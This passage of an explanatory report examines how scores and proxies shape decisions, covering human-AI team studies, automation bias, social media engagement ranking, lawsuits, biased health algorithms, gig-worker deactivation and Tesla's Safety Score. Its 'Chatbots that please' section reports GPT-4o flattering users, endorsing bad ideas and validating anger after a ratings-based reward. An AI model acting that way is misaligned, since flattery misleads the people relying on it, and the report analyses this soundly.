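Better evidence on underuse comes from experiments that measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

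The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study that used the same design for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
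| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews must have overruled more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. Blind trust cannot explain why they scored lower than the AI, because accepting every answer would have given them the same 73%. For example, someone who overrules the AI on 20 reviews out of 100 might correct 8 errors and introduce 12, which lowers accuracy from 73% to 69%. Vaccaro's team suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when it is wrong.

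This is a problem for any organisation that buys software because it is more accurate than its staff and then relies on the same staff to catch the software's errors. Human review may still be worthwhile if the law requires it or if some errors are much worse than others. If the 8 corrections spared civilians whom the software had marked as fighters, and the 12 new errors let fighters escape, a commander might reasonably accept the lower accuracy.

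The comparison is also somewhat biased against the combinations, because the higher of two noisy scores is probably inflated by luck. Results also varied widely between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction.

Newer systems have not obviously solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the first set. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need confirmation.

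Professionals can follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and discount it when it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists received suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted an AI's correct advice.

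### Numbers beside words

A machine's recommendation often appears as a number next to other information in words or pictures. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, found that this mix of formats alone can change a decision. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, on choices such as which hotel to book or which employee to promote. None of the main experiments involved advice from a machine.

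In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second, although both groups had essentially the same information. Similar shifts appeared in a hiring task with real financial incentives and in real donations to charity.

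Chang and colleagues tested whether people took the number as a hint that somebody considered that attribute important. In a choice between restaurants, participants were about as likely to call cost the more important factor whether or not it appeared as a number. The researchers prefer the explanation that numbers are easier to compare, which is consistent with the effect weakening when the numbers were harder to process. The effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, whatever their actual skill, so analysts who work with figures all day may still be affected.

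If the effect carries over to targeting, a man's score of 92 could outweigh a written note that his neighbours know him as a baker. The effect could also favour caution, because it gives more weight to whatever is expressed as a number. If staff give expected civilian deaths as a figure and describe the military advantage only in words, officers choosing between strikes may lean towards the one with fewer expected deaths.

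### What happens when designers try to help

A popular remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the advice, so that the machine's answer can't shape their first impression. Participants in all the simulated targeting experiments decided first, and Holbrook's participants still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. It also leaves a record of how often people change their answers after seeing the advice, which an organisation could use to check whether the changes were improvements.

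Holbrook and colleagues also propose requiring people to think for a period before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, but they tested neither. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance. The task in that experiment was planning healthy meals, where a delay matters little, but a missile crew may have only seconds to act.

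Warnings about a system as a whole have had modest effects, and they do not identify which recommendations are wrong. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised the share of answers that people changed on its advice by only 1.7 percentage points. The effect was larger among the West Point cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as tested.

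Displaying the AI's confidence in each answer could do that, if the figures are accurate. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, neither displayed confidence nor explanations made a significant difference on average. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations, but this is only an association across studies that differed in many other ways. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that make people verify an answer independently. They also warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

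Giving the person and the machine different parts of a task looks more promising. For a strike, software might estimate the blast radius while an officer checks who is in the building. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier meta-analysis fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the larger 2026 set, dividing the work was associated with better results, but few studies so far have tested this by random assignment, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

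Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports researchers' advice that anyone presenting a choice should stress the size of whatever they can't quantify. For instance, a doctor discussing treatment for terminal cancer might need to spend longer on quality of life than on the expected number of extra months.

### From volunteers to trained staff

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing about the task should make these personnel behave differently from the public. But the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, which counts against this argument. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Error rates from online participants are therefore a poor estimate of those in a trained unit, although the radiologists'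 results show that expertise is not enough to prevent the problem.

Holbrook's team say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. A real analyst can usually consult other sources and colleagues, and has a career to lose. But the volunteers were not tired, under fire, or limited to the few seconds per target that early reports from Gaza described. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

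Trained staff who have long used a good system may be less careful than volunteers who are new to it, and a dozen trials with an unfamiliar robot cannot show how this complacency develops. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn's team cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a similar result for recruiters, who read CVs less carefully and performed worse with a high-quality AI than with a deliberately imperfect one.

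People may be more resistant to a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. But people are not always aware of what influenced them, and someone who distrusts a machine's ethics may still accept its factual claims, such as that a building is empty.

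Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were students who had not yet served as officers, and the researchers recommend repeating it with sergeants and mid-career officers. They also note that staff could be under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even careful individuals would make bad decisions. A more realistic test would slip a few recommendations known to be wrong, and a few known omissions, into a long exercise for analysts who had already used the system for months.

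## Field experiments and internal records on engagement metrics in apps

App companies can run experiments that would be hard to arrange with military analysts. They change a ranking for thousands of long-time users, keep the change in place for months, and log what everyone does. The companies keep most results private, but leaks, lawsuits and a few academic collaborations have made some public.

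### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the software chooses from far more posts than the person will read. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the person will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total.

In an invented example, a user could see either a cousin's graduation photo or a rumour that the council will ban dogs from the park. The model gives the photo a 30% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share. The figures for the rumour are 8%, 6% and 2%. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5.

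| Weight on a comment | Score of the photo | Score of the rumour | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | Photo |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Rumour |
| 30 | 0.95 | 1.98 | Rumour |

The order of the posts changes when the weight on a comment passes 4.25. The predictions are the same in every row, so a more accurate model would not determine which post belongs at the top. Someone at the company has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and the same weight applies to comments that congratulate the cousin and comments that insult the council.

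### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. It said that these conversations were better for people's well-being than passive scrolling. Internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, suggest that Facebook was also worried about its business, because comments and other interactions had been falling during 2017. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*.

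The new score, called "meaningful social interactions", gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a share without text, and 30 for a comment that the company classed as significant. It then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

After the change, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a divisive post had done unusually well while work his staff were prouder of had not. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe said they had shifted towards attacks on opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, so their accounts are weak evidence of how large the effect was. The accounts are consistent with Campbell's warning that pressure on an indicator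 can distort the work itself.

The evidence on angry reactions is better because Facebook changed their weight and observed the result. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. After several smaller cuts, Facebook reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall, so the company could have made the change years earlier with little loss of engagement.

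Another part of the score rewarded posts that the model predicted would pass through a long chain of shares. Staff found that removing this part reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 the company removed it for posts about politics and health. According to an internal note, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interaction. A drop in the score, which had begun as a proxy for users' well-being, thus counted against a change meant to protect them.

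Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. The documents support a narrower claim than the one Facebook denied. They are evidence that the weights affected what people saw and, less certainly, what some publishers produced. Both could be true even if the feed had no effect on national politics.

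### Feeds compared with what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023; published in a journal in 2025) reports a direct test of Twitter's ranking by outside researchers. In February 2023, about 800 users installed a browser extension that collected the first posts in their personalised feed and in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about individual posts, including whether they wanted to see similar posts.

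In the personalised feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said that the political posts in the personalised feed made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all posts, however, they slightly preferred the personalised selection.

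A chronological feed favours accounts that post all day. Across the study, Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the first ten posts of the personalised feed than in those of the chronological one, and the New York Times 394 fewer times. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,236 more times. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that month that engineers had deliberately boosted his posts. An audit of a live system measures the combined effect of all its rules, so part of the difference for Musk may be unrelated to engagement.

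Academics ran a larger set of experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report one of them in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* More than 20,000 users on each platform consented to take part, and for three months the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed instead of the usual one.

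People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw about half as much content with uncivil language, but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on how polarised people were or how much they knew about politics. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds also left polarisation unchanged, but reduced people's knowledge of the news.

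These results are evidence against the idea that switching off engagement ranking would quickly calm political hostility. They are less relevant to the Polish party, because the experiment changed the feeds of individuals while everyone else's stayed the same, so politicians had no reason to post differently. Three months is also short compared with the years participants had already spent on the apps. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ordinary feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual during the study, making the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

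Changing which posts people see can affect their attitudes when the change is more specific than a switch to a chronological feed. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days before the 2024 election. Moving the posts down made users about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up had the opposite effect. The shift was small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The chronological feeds tested in 2020 reduced some kinds of bad content but increased others, which may be why they had no comparable effect.

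### Why people keep watching what they would rather not

When users click on posts that they say they don't want, their survey answers may be too flattering, or their clicks may not reflect their considered preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, model the second possibility with Manish Raghavan in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which responds to whatever comes next, and a considered side, which weighs the value of the content against other uses of the time. The considered side decides whether to open the app, but after each item the impulsive side may carry on regardless of what the considered side would choose.

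A simplified version shows how this affects an engagement metric. Suppose the first thing a user sees is a message from a friend, worth 4 units more to her than anything else she could be doing. Every clip after that is worth 0.4 units less than the alternative. If she decided deliberately, she would stop after the message, but after each item impulse keeps her watching with probability p. The expected number of items is then 1/(1 − p).

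| Probability p that impulse continues | Expected items if she opens the app | Expected net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −3.6 |

If the company raises p from 0.80 to 0.90, viewing doubles and the user loses most of the benefit. She still opens the app because the visit is worth slightly more than nothing. If p reaches 0.95, her considered side does better by deleting the app, so her viewing falls to zero. A test that ended before she deleted the app would record this second increase as another success.

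The same rise in viewing could come from clips becoming more worthwhile. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from viewing time alone, however much of it a company collects. They would need other evidence, such as whether people plan to use the app, regret a session, or pay for software that blocks the app.

The model doesn't show that the considered side is always right. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, which the model's paper cites, found that customers of a DVD rental service kept documentaries and similar films longer than light entertainment before returning them. Impulse may have kept customers from watching what they really wanted to watch. Or they may have wanted to be the sort of people who watch documentaries, and would have enjoyed their evenings less if they had watched them.

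### Chatbots that please

A chatbot company can ask users whether they like its answers as well as count their visits. Seeking approval in this way went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and validated doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

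The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. The company thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

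According to OpenAI, the update did well on its standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI went with the positive figures over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision, and said that in future it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. Studies since Meehl's generally favour a formula over an expert's impression, but those formulas predicted the outcome of interest, whereas OpenAI's metrics didn't track the quality its testers had noticed.

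*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta predict whether a new version of an AI assistant will increase engagement. A randomised test on real users takes seven days, and there are more versions than test slots. The team therefore trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours. Each new version answers the same 4,832 prompts, the classifier scores its answers, and a formula combines the change in score with a few other facts about the version.

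In a test on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the formula made 75 firm predictions. Of these, 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction. In the other 17 cases, the real effect was too uncertain to call. The classifier alone made 72 firm predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed in the wrong direction.

Much of the improvement came from accounting for whether the new version belonged to a higher or lower tier of model than the current one. All 31 of the classifier's wrong-direction predictions were in comparisons between tiers. Within a tier, the formula got 25 of its 42 firm predictions right, and the classifier alone got 23 of 40. Meta uses the method mainly to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of instructions, and the options are usually in the same tier. The headline figure therefore overstates how much the formula helps with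 those choices.

Li's team state that "the optimization target is not user welfare". Their label can't distinguish a satisfied user from a frustrated one. A user who gets a wrong answer to a tax question at noon and returns at two counts as a success. If the answer is right and the user has no further questions until next week, the label records a failure. The team also warn that tuning a system towards this target can reward needlessly long interactions.

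They recommend using the prediction only to decide which versions to test, with randomised experiments and human review before release. This reduces the danger of a wrong prediction but offers less protection against a version that brings people back for bad reasons, because the randomised experiments also measure engagement. Choosing the highest scorers from many candidates also optimises for the classifier's score, even though nobody trains the assistant on it directly. Only the human reviewers could object that a popular version is bad for people, and OpenAI did not heed its testers when they raised a similar objection.

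### What the lawsuits disclosed

Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies for designing apps to be addictive. Their lawyers have obtained internal records showing that managers directly pursued time spent. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% the following year. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". MLex, a legal news service, reports on slides about 2017 that listed time spent as a "top line goal" and "under 13s" as a "big bet".

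Zuckerberg testified that the company no longer has goals for time spent, and that people use Instagram more because it is valuable. The emails show that time spent was a target, but they can't refute the second claim, because either a better product or a stronger pull on impulse could increase time spent. They also don't show whether managers had come to believe that time spent was what users wanted, which would be value capture, or simply wanted the advertising revenue.

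Meta's surveys come closer to measuring users' experience. In a 2021 survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform within one week and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. In another internal document, one in five teenagers said they felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive. Lawyers for the states quoted the one-in-five figure to the court, and Meta's lawyers quoted the 41%. Neither figure shows what the apps caused, because there was no comparison group and unhappy teenagers may use the apps differently.

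Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, told a senior executive that harm was much more common in users' accounts than in Meta's published prevalence figures. Both could be accurate, because Meta measures the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.05% and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week, she sees one such post a week on average. If those posts are spread at random, about 63% of teenagers would see at least one that week. Surveys also count hurtful experiences that break no rule. Béjar testified that the company was "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it", so the choice of metric is important.

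Only one of the test cases brought by individual users has produced a verdict. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers said the jurors split ten to two, MLex reported. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta is appealing.

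Later cases were settled before a jury could decide them. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that Snap settled with two teenagers in early November, days after Meta and weeks after TikTok and YouTube. The courts had chosen these cases as samples to show how juries would treat thousands of similar claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out that the parties learn little if they keep settling the sample cases. Gregory Dickinson, also a law professor, thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on whether a particular feature caused a particular person's harm, but don't want to risk arguing them before a jury.

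The largest settlement came in August 2026, nine days into a trial in Oakland brought by four states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an agreement with 52 attorneys general under which Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations. Meta would limit teenagers' daily and night-time use, hide like counts from them by default, and let them switch to a chronological feed without personalisation. An independent auditor would have access to Meta's internal data, but the states would apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

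The agreement limits the time teenagers spend but keeps engagement ranking as the default within that limit. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that it doesn't address infinite scroll. The agreement also expands parental controls, although Meta's own research may cast doubt on their effectiveness. Fortune (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyer said a company survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, called Project Myst, found that parental supervision and controls made little difference. This account of the research comes from a lawyer opposing Meta.

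### The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July. In September, its spokesperson said that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered anything satisfactory enough to close the cases (Eunews, 2026).

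A second preliminary finding against TikTok followed in November, about "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos on a subject such as weight loss leads to many more. According to advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on preferences that users state explicitly, and test its algorithm regularly. The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over that choice. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Neither company has been fined over addictive design, and both can still contest the findings.

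European users can already turn personalisation off, but hardly anyone does. A Commission official said that only 0.2% do so on TikTok, according to an Armenian report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Users may prefer the personalised feed, or they may not know about the setting. Either way, the optional chronological feed in Meta's American settlement will probably change little. EPIC, a US privacy group, proposes changing the default so that every feed uses only preferences the user has expressed, unless an adult opts in to ranking by engagement.

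### Ranking by what people say

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), reports that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company found that users were more likely to consider a post bad if it had a wide reach. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and tested a ranking that moved posts it marked as bad further down the feed. Users saw fewer of these posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits but left more of the posts in place.

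Milli and colleagues simulated a similar change for Twitter by reordering the posts they had collected according to whether each user wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility to the other political side, but it also favoured posts from the user's own side, because people tended to reject posts from the other. The researchers also tried putting the less hostile posts first among those a user rated equally, which reduced hostility without the same bias towards the user's own side.

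Survey answers are also scarce. If a user sees 300 posts a day and answers one in ten of her weekly survey questions, the company gets one answer for every 21,000 posts she sees. To rank the other posts, it needs a model that predicts her answers from her behaviour and similar users' answers, so the survey becomes another proxy. If the model learns that people who watch a video to the end usually say they liked it, viewing time will again influence the ranking.

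The wording and timing of the question also matter. Although thumbs-up ratings are explicit preferences, they appear to have helped make GPT-4o's answers flattering, because people gave them right after reading something pleasant about themselves. Asking a week later whether the advice had worked would have tested the answers better, but far fewer people would have replied.

The loss of visits that worried Facebook may sometimes be temporary. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Meta's analysts, describes a year-long experiment in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, but by the end both use and satisfaction had improved. Most product tests are much shorter than a year, and a team that stopped this one after a few weeks would have resumed sending the notifications.

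## Audits of apps and programs that score people

An auditor compares a score with a separate measure of the quality it is supposed to track. To audit a fraud score, an investigator might take 500 drivers whom the software flagged and 500 whom it passed, look into each case thoroughly, and count how often the software was right. This requires both groups' scores and reliable evidence of what the drivers did. The company that produced the scores usually holds most of this information and has little reason to share it.

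### A health program that predicted costs

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually complete records for a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The records included the program's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and what later happened to the patients. At the hospital they studied, the program automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

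The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The program did not use race as an input. The problem arose because its makers used cost as a proxy for need. The program used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions,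 Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on patients, the team simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be known in advance, and only ever replaced White patients with Black ones.

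In a more realistic test, the team changed the label the models were trained to predict. They trained three new models in the same way, on the same hospital's data and without race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
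|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would have been defensible, and the three models were about equally accurate by the usual measures, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

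The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The audit also relied on proxies. Doctors can record a chronic condition only in patients they see, so if Black patients got less care, the records probably understate how ill they were. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, but the audit did not test that assumption.

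### Ratings, fraud scores and deactivation

Ride-hailing and delivery companies manage their workers largely through scores. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven platforms in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex. It describes software that adjusts the number of jobs a worker receives, and the pay for those jobs, based on measures such as customer ratings, acceptance rates and on-time deliveries. A platform can also *deactivate* workers, shutting them out of the app temporarily or permanently.

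A customer rating measures how pleased the passenger was, which depends only partly on the driver. Suppose an app deactivates drivers whose average over their last 100 trips falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver who gets one star from 10 passengers and five stars from the rest averages exactly 4.6. If 5 of those 10 were angry about the fare or the traffic, half of the one-star ratings she could get without being deactivated were for things she doesn't control. An auditor could check for this by comparing ratings with a separate record of driving, such as speed and braking data, but the platform holds both.

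Human Rights Watch had to rely on workers' own accounts. It surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023, 40 of whom had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. That is fewer than 20 people, from a sample that the organisation says does not represent other workers. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. But almost all the deactivated workers said they struggled to understand how to appeal, so some innocent workers may never have cleared their names.

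Even a reliable figure of this kind would describe the system's *precision*, the share of flagged people who have done what the software suspects. Its *false positive rate*, the share of innocent people it flags, could still be low. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 cheat, and its software flags 900 of the cheats and 1% of the honest drivers, which is 990 people. Only 48% of the 1,890 flagged drivers are cheats, yet the platform could truthfully say that it wrongly flags just 1% of honest drivers.

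Much depends on whether anyone properly checks the flags that software like this raises. In a Dutch case, four drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only detects suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team must agree before deactivating an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The court accepted this because the drivers did not contest it, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021).

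The appeal court in Amsterdam asked for more evidence. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but nobody had spoken to the drivers. WageIndicator's summary of the appeal, *April 2023*, reports that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples of the risk team contacting drivers after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

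A related case concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, which used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings to allocate work and fares, according to the AI Incident Database. Neither case established how accurate the scores were. The drivers were asking for data that would let them start to check. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that, six months after the appeal ruling, the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

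According to Personnel Today, Uber said that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that disclosing more would reveal trade secrets. Some secrecy also has a practical purpose, since cheats who knew exactly what triggers a flag could avoid it. And a platform that waited for a full investigation before suspending a driver might leave a dangerous one on the road. These are reasons not to publish the rules, and perhaps to suspend someone quickly, but they don't justify withholding the records from an independent auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

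Such an auditor could learn a lot from how often the reviewers overrule the software. If the reviewers confirm 995 flags out of 1,000, either the software is very accurate or they aren't really checking. The auditor could tell which by having a separate team reinvestigate a random sample of the flags from scratch, including interviews with the drivers.

### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla, unlike the ride-hailing companies, publishes the formula it uses to score drivers. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes version 3.0, which a post by the vendor Basenor, *Tesla Safety Score v3.0 Is Live* (2026), dates to about April 2026. The car records seven things about manual driving, and the formula converts them into a predicted number of collisions per million miles. With the figures rounded, it is:

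Predicted collisions = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.008^T × 1.002^F × 1.181^D × 1.030^N × 1.040^S × 1.011^U

Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

B is the percentage for hard braking, T for aggressive turning, F for following too closely, N for late-night driving, S for excessive speeding and U for driving without a seat belt. D is 1 if the car's self-driving features shut off because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and 0 otherwise. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines hard braking in version 2.2 as the share of braking time in which the car loses speed faster than 6.7 mph per second.

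The formula gives a driver with no faults exactly 100. The other rows in this table change one measure at a time.

| Driver's record | Predicted collisions per million miles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.328 | 100.0 |
| Following too closely, 20% | 0.340 | 99.3 |
| Self-driving features shut off after ignored warnings | 0.387 | 96.6 |
| Hard braking, 1% | 0.413 | 95.1 |
| Late-night driving, 10% | 0.441 | 93.5 |

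A nurse who drives carefully but finishes work at 3 a.m. can get a lower score from Tesla than someone who regularly tailgates. This may be reasonable for an insurer, because collisions are more common at night whoever is driving. It is less reasonable as feedback on how well she drives, which Tesla says is another purpose of the score.

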